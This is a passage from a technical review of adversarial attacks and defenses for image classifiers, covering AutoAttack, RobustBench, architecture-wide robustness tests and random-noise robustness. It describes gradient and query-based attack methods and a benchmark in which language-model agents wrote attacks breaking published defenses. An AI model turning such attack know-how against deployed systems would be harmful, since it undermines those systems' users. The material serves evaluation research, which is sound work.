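where $\ell_{(1)}$ and $\ell_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The top of the fraction is the true class's lead over its closest rival, so the loss turns positive once another class overtakes it. For a correctly classified picture with top scores of 10, 7 and 5, the loss is −0.6. It is still −0.6 if the scores are 1,000, 700 and 500, so a defense can't hide the gradient by inflating its scores.

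AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and targets, one at a time, the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original picture. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. The attack succeeds if any of the nine searches succeeds, so together they act as one untargeted attack. They are usually stronger than a single untargeted search with five random restarts. On one CIFAR-10 defense, they lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

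The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that moves a picture across the boundary between its true class and another class. It treats the boundary as flat near the current picture, moves the picture toward it, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the scores themselves, which do not vanish just because the network is confident.

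The last attack, the Square Attack, needs no gradient. It alters randomly placed square patches of the picture and keeps the alterations that move the network's scores closer to a wrong answer. In AutoAttack, it can query the network up to 5,000 times per picture.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because any one attack can fail where another succeeds. Against a defense by Xiao and co-authors, for example, FAB never fooled the network, while the Square Attack cut robust accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

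### What the 2020 re-test found

The 49 networks came from papers at leading conferences, and most of them classified CIFAR-10 or MNIST pictures. All of them produced the same output every time for the same image. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 networks, and more than 30 points below it for eight. The published figure was lower than AutoAttack's for only one network, by 0.03 points. That figure came from running PGD with 180 random restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

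Six CIFAR-10 networks show how the results varied. Their designers were Carmon and co-authors, Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and co-authors, Wang and Zhang, Xiao and co-authors, and Pang and co-authors. The budget was 8/255 or, for the Atzmon and Xiao networks, the almost identical 0.031. All figures except clean accuracy are robust accuracies:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Original report | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
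|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Mądry | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
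| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The original figure for the Wang and Zhang network implied that an attacker could make it misclassify about 28% of the images it normally got right. AutoAttack did so for 71% of them. The network had looked more robust than Carmon's, but under AutoAttack it was less than half as robust.

The errors were smaller for 36 of the 49 networks, whose published figures were at most 10 points too high. Croce and Hein said that some of the researchers whose figures were too high had tried to follow the 2019 guide to testing defenses. They blamed the errors on the lack of a reliable test that doesn't need to be adjusted for each new defense.

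They also tested defenses with a random component, which can give different answers to the same picture. To reduce the effect of the randomness, they averaged 20 gradient calculations at each step of APGD. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them. In one test it fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%.

### Adversarial training and the best current results

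The most robust networks in the re-test used variations of adversarial training, the method that Mądry and colleagues had developed with PGD. The training program attacks each batch of images, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big] .$$

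The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is ordinary training, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training images. The method takes a lot of computation because each training step includes a multi-step attack.

Progress since then is easiest to follow on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built around AutoAttack. They run the tests themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. To qualify, a network must have a usable gradient, always give the same answer for the same image, and not run an optimization procedure for each image. They argue that defenses outside these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them.

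Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyzed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard in July 2026:

| Images and budget | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best network | Correct answers overturned on the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% | 9% |
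| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% | 40% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% | 21% |

CIFAR-100 is a set of small images like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. The last column is the attack success rate among correctly classified images, calculated from the two accuracies before it. The best networks in all four groups use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records don't cover more recent defenses.

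Defenses have made vulnerable images less common. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network can have a robust accuracy of 0%, while the best defended one now reaches 75.28%. An attacker with full access can still make that defended network misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. The best ImageNet network has a similar failure rate, but at half the perturbation limit.

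### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared defended networks with undefended ones of exactly the same design wherever a published result was available. The defended networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, 4.0 with the L2 budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The undefended results came from separate papers and software collections, so differences in training probably account for part of these gaps.

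The gap in clean accuracy is larger when the most robust network is compared with the best undefended network of any design. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended network has a clean accuracy of 99.50%, or one error in 200 pictures, and the most robust network makes about 13 times as many errors. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is 91.00% for the best undefended network and 78.80% for the most robust one. Some defenses have lowered clean accuracy far more, and the least accurate CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard classifies under 45% of unaltered pictures correctly.

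Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that all errors do equal harm and that the best undefended network fails on every picture an attacker has altered. The most robust CIFAR-10 network then makes fewer errors than the undefended one only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. For ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. Both thresholds would be lower if errors caused by attackers did more harm than ordinary ones.

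Defenses now reduce accuracy on clean images less than they used to. Defended ImageNet networks from 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.56%, compared with 77.35% for those from 2024. Researchers disagree about whether the loss could ever be eliminated. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis in which the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is inherent, and later work arguing that better training can reconcile the two.

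### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

Because AutoAttack is a fixed public test, designers can keep adjusting a defense until AutoAttack fails, even if another attack would still succeed. Anticipating this, Croce and colleagues made their software warn users when a result looks unreliable, and they invite other researchers to test the listed networks with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense. The leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy from any attack next to AutoAttack's result. For the top three networks on the CIFAR-10 list in 2021, robust accuracy under the strongest known attack was at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's result.

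Later attacks have outperformed AutoAttack on more networks. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested nearly 50 defended networks and found lower robust accuracy than existing methods had on every one, using about a tenth as many steps. Their attack first records which starting directions lead to adversarial examples on a given network, then starts more often in similar directions when it restarts. It also stops attacking the images that look hardest and spends the remaining steps on the others.

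*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites another attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. It also describes evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

The counts don't show that the leaderboard is far off, because an attack can win all of these comparisons by only a hundredth of a point. In at least one case, AutoAttack came very close to the true robust accuracy. It left an MNIST network with 93.96%, and a formal proof guarantees at least 93.32%.

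The largest recent corrections involve defenses that RobustBench's rules exclude. One of these, diffusion purification, uses an image generator to clean each picture through a random process before the network classifies it. Talluri summarizes a 2025 study in which the method's apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers calculated the gradient through the generator correctly and sampled enough random runs of the cleaning process. The defense still failed when it cleaned each picture several times and took a majority vote.

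### AI agents that build the attacks

An adaptive attack takes expert work, because someone has to understand the defense and write new code to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents based on language models could do this work. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defenses that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyze.

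For each defense, an agent had to alter 1,000 images within a standard budget. The researchers counted a defense as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy. The agent worked in four stages: run the defense correctly, make it possible to compute a gradient, try FGSM, and extend the attack to many steps. With the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, the agent never obtained a usable gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

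The final version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), included newer models:

| Agent | Course defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The 63% of research defenses that no agent broke are not necessarily robust, since many of the agents' failures had to do with software. The threshold also counts some partly effective defenses as unbroken. The Mądry network would be one of them, because its robust accuracy of 44.04% is just above half of its clean accuracy, even though AutoAttack overturns about half of its correct answers. The agents' models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

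### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training trains a network against one kind of change, but an attacker can use another. For CIFAR-10 images, the L-infinity budget of 8/255 and the L2 budget of 0.5 each allow changes that the other rules out, so a network that is robust within one budget may not be robust within the other.

Talluri tested ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with several kinds of attack and found that their worst-case robust accuracy was 23.5 points below their average across attacks. His review also covers MultiRobustBench, a 2023 study that tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the networks did worse than random guessing. The worst case is a very demanding standard when there are 180 combinations of attack type and strength, but an attacker who can choose freely would look for that combination.

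Critics object that any limit on the size of a change is arbitrary, and that small changes are only one way to fool a network. Croce and colleagues accept that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They reply that researchers chose the usual limits so that a permitted change should not alter what a picture shows. A network that misclassifies a picture changed within those limits is therefore clearly wrong, which is harder to establish for larger or more complicated changes.

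A recent experiment shows how much robust accuracy can leave out. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four defended ImageNet networks with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently labeled differently, for instance as "lion" and "race car." Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

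Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because a person who agreed with one of the two networks disagreed with the other. The networks with the highest robust accuracy did no better than the rest, which is more informative. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other defended networks that were not used to create the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

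## Every network in one design space under the same attacks

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every network that one set of design rules can produce, 6,466 designs in all, none with a defense. Testing every design kept the researchers' choice of networks from skewing their estimate of how common vulnerabilities are within that set. That choice could have skewed estimates from the other studies, since QuadAttacK's four targets were famous networks and the defended networks in the later tests came from conferences and a leaderboard.

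Every network in the design space made many errors under attack, even when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. Accuracy depended heavily on the attack, and at that limit it ranged from 19% to 70% for the most accurate designs.

### How the design space works

The rules come from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of networks that Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang published in 2020 for research on neural architecture search, in which programs look for good network designs. All the networks have the same overall layout, which repeats a small block called the cell many times, and they differ only inside the cell.

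A cell has four points (an input, two intermediate points and an output) and six links, one between each pair of points. Each link does one of five things:

- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each new value from a three-by-three patch of old ones;
- a 1×1 convolution, which works on one position at a time;
- averaging over each three-by-three patch;
- passing the values on unchanged;
- blocking them.

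Five options for each of six links give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. Because some links pass their input on unchanged or block it, differently drawn cells can perform the same calculation, so only 6,466 designs are distinct.

Dong and Yang had trained every design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a set of ImageNet photographs in 120 classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They trained each network the same way, with 200 passes through the training images and random flips and crops for variety. Jung and colleagues attacked all 19,398 resulting networks.

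Testing every network in a design space avoids selecting networks for their popularity or performance. It also lets researchers compare designs that differ in a single link. However, someone still has to choose the rules that define the space, and a count of designs gives equal weight to ones that nobody would use. For example, one design blocks every path through the cell, so its network must give the same answer for every picture. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test is 10%, which no attack can lower.

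Jung and colleagues used four attacks with an L-infinity budget: FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, and two attacks from AutoAttack (APGD with 100 steps and Square Attack with 5,000 search steps). They ran each attack at seven budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255, and FGSM at several more. For each combination of network, attack and budget, they recorded the network's accuracy, the probabilities it assigned to its answers, and how often it mistook each class for every other class.

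### Four attacks at the same budget

The clearest comparison of the attacks is on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. Jung and colleagues had several search programs look for good designs. One of these, local search, repeatedly moves from a design to a better one that differs in a single link. The researchers ran it 100 times with clean accuracy as the goal and 100 times with accuracy under FGSM as the goal, and averaged the results:

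| Attack at 1/255 | Accuracy of designs chosen for clean accuracy | Share of their correct answers overturned | Accuracy of designs chosen for FGSM accuracy | Highest accuracy of any design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | – | 93.86% | 94.68% |
| FGSM | 63.95% | 32% | 69.10% | 69.24% |
| PGD | 41.17% | 57% | 48.27% | 58.85% |
| APGD | 18.74% | 80% | 23.18% | 54.02% |
| Square Attack | 69.59% | 26% | 69.47% | 73.61% |

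The Square Attack overturned about a quarter of the networks' correct answers, while APGD overturned four fifths. Both attacks had the same limit on the size of the change, and the networks came from the same searches. A study that used only the Square Attack would therefore have underestimated how many correct answers an attacker could overturn.

FGSM did poorly because it takes only one step, and the Square Attack because it works without a gradient.

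PGD's weakness is more surprising because it is the standard benchmark attack. According to Jung and colleagues, their version pushed each picture toward the class that the network gave the lowest probability. Any error lowers accuracy, but the least likely class is usually hard to reach. A slight change might make the network label a cat "dog," while this attack would keep pushing the picture toward a class like "truck." APGD instead raised the loss for the true class, so it could produce whichever error was easiest.

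The step size may also have weakened PGD. Jung and colleagues kept their software's default of 0.01/0.3, which is probably a fraction of the budget. If so, 40 steps can move a pixel value by at most 1.33 times the budget, while its allowed range is two budgets wide. A value that first moved in the wrong direction might not reach the other end of the range. APGD avoids this problem because its first steps are much larger.

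The APGD result means that the most accurate designs have a true robust accuracy of at most about 19%. The last column of the table shows the highest accuracy that any network in the design space kept under each attack, and a different design may hold each record. No network kept more than 54% accuracy under APGD, so each of the 6,466 networks misclassified at least 46% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures when an attacker could change each pixel value by a single step. Some of those errors are ordinary mistakes that a network makes even without an attack, and these are frequent in the worst designs.

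### Larger budgets

The gap between the average design and the best one grew at larger perturbation budgets, and Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture matters. *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averaged each design's accuracy over FGSM and PGD at 3/255 and 8/255. Even the top design in the Jung collection reached only about 30%, though neither attack was strong.

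As the FGSM perturbation budget increased, the networks assigned lower probabilities to their correct predictions. The probabilities of their wrong predictions rose at first and then fell. An attacked network can therefore assign a fairly high probability to a wrong prediction, so its probability does not reliably indicate an error.

The order of the designs also became hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues compared rankings with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. At 8/255, the ranking by clean accuracy correlated strongly with the ranking under FGSM (0.89) but only weakly with the ranking under PGD (0.32). This may be partly because a strong enough attack drives the accuracy of good networks toward 0%, below the 10% accuracy of the design that ignores its input.

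The rankings also did not carry over well from one set of images to another. Jung and colleagues found that the rankings on the three sets were positively correlated for FGSM, but that the correlation was close to zero or even negative for the other attacks.

### How much the design matters

Larger networks were generally more robust, so Jung and colleagues also compared the 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of weights. On CIFAR-10, these designs' accuracy, averaged over all attacks and budgets, ranged from about 21% to 40%.

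Most of the 20 best designs ran their two convolutions one after the other. None had a convolution on the direct link from the cell's input to its output. Jung and colleagues suspect that stacked convolutions help, but call this a first observation. Small changes can matter too. When they replaced one 3×3 convolution with averaging in the design with the highest clean accuracy, the new design had fewer weights and lower clean accuracy but was more robust.

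The range from 21% to 40% is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't measure how common vulnerable images are, because each figure is an average over strong and weak attacks. The four accuracies in the first column of the table average 48%, but accuracy under APGD is only 19%. The averages also include several budgets, some so small that saving the picture as an ordinary file would usually erase the change. Adding more tiny budgets to the test would raise the average without making any network safer.

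Choosing a good design gave little protection against APGD, the strongest attack. Local search for accuracy under FGSM raised accuracy under APGD from 18.74% to 23.18% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.79 points. The record is 54%, so more resistant designs exist, but this search didn't find them.

Predicting robustness from a design before training is also difficult. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) took 15 quick measurements of each untrained network, such as its number of weights and how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of the designs and tested it on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the model explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy but only 66% of the variation in accuracy under APGD at 1/255. With only the most informative measurement, it explained 84% of the variation in clean accuracy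 and almost none of the variation under attack.

### The same designs with adversarial training

Wu and colleagues retrained all 6,466 designs, this time with adversarial training at 8/255, and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. They trained each design three times on each of the three image sets, which produced about 58,000 networks and took roughly 107,000 GPU hours. Their tests included FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255.

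The best design averaged about 60% over those four tests on CIFAR-10, twice the best average without adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 79.5%. Under PGD, its accuracy fell as the budget grew:

| Budget | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best design under PGD | 69.2% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

At 8/255, then, PGD still overturned 39% of its correct answers. RobustBench's record holder, a much larger network, does considerably better.

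Adversarial training also made the attacks about equally effective. On this design at 3/255, accuracy was 69.8% under FGSM, 69.3% under the Square Attack and 69.2% under PGD. On the undefended networks, results had differed by about 50 points at only 1/255. The gap probably shrank because adversarial training makes the loss change more smoothly around each picture, so a single gradient still gives a good attack direction across the whole perturbation budget.

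Only one of the designs Wu and colleagues checked for gradient masking showed a possible sign of it. The best network with four of the six links blocked kept 45.3% accuracy under PGD but 44.3% under the Square Attack, a difference of only one point.

After adversarial training, accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 still varied by design, from about 40% to 70%. In the ten best designs, most links were 3×3 convolutions, but the direct link from input to output usually passed values on unchanged. Networks with higher clean accuracy were now almost always more robust. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 0.985.

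The earlier PGD results on undefended networks poorly predicted which designs would do best with adversarial training, with a correlation of only 0.38. The earlier FGSM results predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.94, probably because they mostly reflected how accurate each design was.

### From small networks to networks in use

The networks in this design space are small convolutional networks for tiny images, and the undefended ones were all trained the same way. Their exact robust accuracies don't apply to networks that classify full-size photographs, and the space contains no vision transformers. The results are better evidence that vulnerability among convolutional networks with ordinary training doesn't depend on a few unlucky design choices. Surveys of ImageNet networks can test whether this holds more widely, but the networks in those surveys are again chosen for their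 prominence.

In an early survey, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017 with full access to their weights. They drew 1,000 test pictures at random and left out those that a network already misclassified. FGSM made the networks predict a randomly chosen class less than 3% of the time. A version of FGSM with several smaller steps succeeded nearly 100% of the time, as did the C&W attack.

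Because almost every attack worked, Su and colleagues compared how large the changes had to be. For six networks that combined accuracy and robustness well, they fitted the line

$$\text{largest pixel change} = 0.062 + 0.029 \,\ln(\text{error rate}),$$

with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the error rate measured on unaltered pictures. For AlexNet, which got 43.1% of pictures wrong, the line gives a change of about 9.6 steps out of 255. For NASNet, the most accurate network, it gives 2.8 steps. Su and colleagues concluded that accuracy came at the price of robustness.

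Architecture affected robustness more than size did. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks, while a small MobileNet with similar accuracy was among the most vulnerable. Adversarial examples mostly transferred only within a family of similar networks, but those generated using VGG networks transferred well to other families.

A far larger collection gives similar results for undefended networks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 publicly available ImageNet networks, including vision transformers. They chose mainly popular or accurate networks and added some with unusual designs. Their main measure was the share of clean accuracy that a network kept under attack. They combined the results for FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255 using a geometric mean, so 40% under one attack and 10% under the other would count as 20%.

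The average was 20%. It fell to 4% when Hesse and colleagues used AutoAttack instead, so AutoAttack overturned about 96% of the correct answers. These averages appear to leave out the highest and lowest tenth of the networks, including the few that had adversarial training.

Hesse and colleagues preferred the weaker attacks for their rankings because AutoAttack reduced nearly all undefended networks to less than 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. They also cite earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect. The weaker attacks are a reasonable choice for ranking networks on nine qualities, but the AutoAttack result is more relevant to estimating how many images are vulnerable.

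The weaker attacks can also overstate a network's robustness. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks with versions trained using a modern recipe of 600 passes through the training data. Under FGSM and PGD, the new recipe raised the share of accuracy the networks kept from 12% to 47%. The researchers suggest that the recipe moves images farther from the boundaries between classes. Under AutoAttack, however, the share rose only from 3% to 5%, so the recipe probably did little more than make the networks harder to attack with simple gradient methods.

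In this collection, more accurate networks tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.44, the opposite of what Su and colleagues had found. Hesse and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the smaller and older collections in earlier work. The two studies also measured robustness differently, since Su and colleagues used the size of successful changes and Hesse and colleagues used accuracy under changes up to a fixed size.

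Adversarial training made a far bigger difference than any of this. In 11 comparisons between networks of the same or similar design, the adversarially trained versions kept 68% of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack, while the ordinarily trained ones kept 4%.

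## Random noise and deliberate search on the same networks

The attacks in the previous sections all search for a harmful change. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also measured how much harm random changes do. They trained 229 networks on seven image datasets, attacked each network, and separately added random noise to the test images.

AutoAttack fooled the ordinarily trained networks on nearly every picture. On five of the seven sets, however, more than 96% of random changes left a correct answer intact, even though they could alter each pixel value as much as the attack could. These results are consistent because a picture can be vulnerable even when few of the possible changes to it cause an error.

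### Probabilistic robustness and ProbAcc

For an image $x$ with true class $y$, probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network still answers correctly after a random perturbation:

$$PR(x, r) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

The radius $r$ limits the perturbation $\delta$, but the researchers must also say how they draw $\delta$ within that limit. By default, Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel value independently by a random amount between $-r$ and $r$, with all amounts equally likely.

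Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimated it by sampling. They drew 100 perturbations for each image, ran the network on the 100 altered images and counted the correct answers. If 97 were correct, the estimate for that image was 97%. They then averaged the estimates over the test images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

An average can hide very different situations. Suppose every image fails under 2% of perturbations on one network, while on another 2% of the images always fail and the rest never do. Both networks average 98%. ProbAcc, a second measure, tells them apart by counting the images that meet a threshold:

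$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[PR(x_i, r) \ge 1-\rho\big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of correctly classified images, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. With $\rho = 0.01$, an image counts only if the network still classifies it correctly under at least 99% of perturbations. The first network in the example scores 0% and the second scores 98%.

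With 100 samples, an image meets the 99% threshold if it fails at most once. This test is rough, because an image with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time.

### One network design, trained three ways

The contrast is clearest for ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The noise radius ranged from 8/255 (about 0.03), which is also the usual limit for attacks, to 0.12, or about 31 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

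| | Ordinary training | Training on random noise | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.85% | 94.17% | 83.83% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 0% | 0% | 46.34% |
| Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.12% | 99.63% |
| Radius 0.08 | 76.19% | 90.92% | 97.89% |
| Radius 0.10 | 61.65% | 82.32% | 96.59% |
| Radius 0.12 | 47.07% | 70.48% | 94.85% |
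| Images that meet the 99% threshold, radius 0.03 | 89.82% | 94.90% | 98.01% |

An attacker can fool the ordinary network on every picture, but only 2.36% of random perturbations at the smallest radius change a correct answer. Most pictures rarely fail. About 5% fail under more than 10% of random perturbations, and the other ProbAcc figures imply that these pictures account for at least 47% of all failures.

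Larger noise harms this network much more. At a radius of 0.12, more than half of the perturbations change a correct answer. Adversarial training nearly removes this weakness, even though the training included no random noise.

Training on random noise improves accuracy on noisy images but not under AutoAttack. A variant that emphasizes the most harmful of 20 random perturbations per image had 33.45% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, but 0% under both the C&W attack and AutoAttack.

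### The denominators behind the comparison

Robust accuracy in the table is a share of all test images, while probabilistic robustness and ProbAcc are shares of the images that each network classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues excluded misclassified images because a network that keeps getting an image wrong under noise is stable on that image but not robust. They found that earlier code for ProbAcc had included such images.

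Among the images each network classifies correctly, AutoAttack causes errors on 100% for the ordinary network and 45% for the adversarially trained one. Random noise at 0.03 causes errors on 2.36% and 0.37%, respectively.

The choice of denominator also affects which network looks best under noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free," and they propose, as a deliberately bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise. But their measure leaves out the pictures that adversarial training causes a network to misclassify in the first place. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness puts them back, and gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both before and after the noise:

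| Noise radius | Ordinary training | Training on random noise | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 92.6% | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 72.3% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 58.5% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.12 | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |

At the smallest radius, the adversarially trained network scores lowest, by about nine points. It overtakes the noise-trained network only at a radius between 0.08 and 0.10. Someone who expects light noise and no attackers would do better with the noise-trained network, which also took a tenth of the time to train.

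### Other images and other noise

The gap between attack and noise appears on all seven sets of images, but its size varies. These are some of the ordinarily trained networks, with noise of radius 0.03:

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness | Images that meet the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L | 98.46% | 0% | 99.30% | 96.34% |
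| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 96.26% | 0.18% | 99.18% | 94.51% |
| ImageNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 79.94% | 0% | 98.92% | 96.23% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.92% | 0% | 96.53% | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.03% | 0% | 85.02% | 66.44% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.92% | 0% | 66.83% | 41.60% |

ImageNet-50 and TinyImageNet are reduced versions of ImageNet, and CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images. On CINIC-10, a third of random perturbations of this size changed a correct answer. A robust accuracy of 0% does not show the difference between CINIC-10 and ImageNet-50.

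The type of noise also matters. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 47.07% of correct answers stayed correct under uniform noise at a radius of 0.12, but only 30.60% did under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise at the same setting. A probabilistic robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the noise distribution.

### Why random changes mostly cancel

The weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples also explains this gap. Suppose the sum has $d$ pixel values and weights of equal size $m$, and the classifier is correct as long as the sum stays above zero. An attacker who moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposite to its weight's sign lowers the sum by $\varepsilon m d$.

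Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each move. Each contribution is $+\varepsilon m$ or $-\varepsilon m$, and they average zero. Because the tosses are independent, the squares of the contributions add up, to $d\,\varepsilon^2 m^2$. The typical size of the total change is the square root of that:

$$\varepsilon m \sqrt{d} .$$

The attacker's change is larger by a factor of $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and about 388 for an ImageNet image.

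The uniform noise in PRBench is weaker still, because most values move by less than the full radius. The typical change shrinks by another factor of $\sqrt{3}$, and the ratio for a CIFAR-10 image becomes 96.

These ratios imply very small probabilities, because a sum of many independent contributions roughly follows a bell curve. Suppose an attacker can fool the classifier on a certain picture by changing every value by 1/255. Random noise with a radius of 8/255 can change each value by up to eight times as much, but its total effect would have to be 12 standard deviations from its average to fool the classifier. The probability of that is about $2 \times 10^{-33}$.

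The same calculation can estimate the size of a successful attack from the noise result. If noise at 8/255 fools the classifier on a picture exactly 1% of the time, the score lies 2.33 standard deviations above zero. An attacker then needs to move each value by only about 0.19/255, a fifth of one step. In this simple model, a picture can meet the 99% threshold even though an attack one fortieth the size of the noise would succeed. This is consistent with nearly 90% of the pictures passing the noise test on a network that AutoAttack can always fool.

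The ratio between the attacker's change and the coin-toss change is the sum of the weights' sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is largest when the weights are equal in size. With 3,072 weights, the ratio is about 55 if they are equal and about 44 if they are drawn from a bell curve. If a classifier used only one pixel value, the ratio would be 1, and a coin toss would match the attacker's direction half the time.

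### Sampling near a boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a limit on how often noise can reveal a vulnerability. They consider a picture at a distance $a$ from a flat boundary between two classes, so the smallest successful attack has an L2 length of $a$. The noise comes from anywhere within a ball of radius $R$ around the picture, where $R$ is at least $a$. The probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

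$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{a^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

The expression in parentheses is less than 1, and the exponent grows with the number of pixel values, so the limit shrinks exponentially as that number increases. For a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is less than $10^{-192}$ when the noise has twice the reach of the smallest attack, and less than one in ten million when it has ten times the reach.

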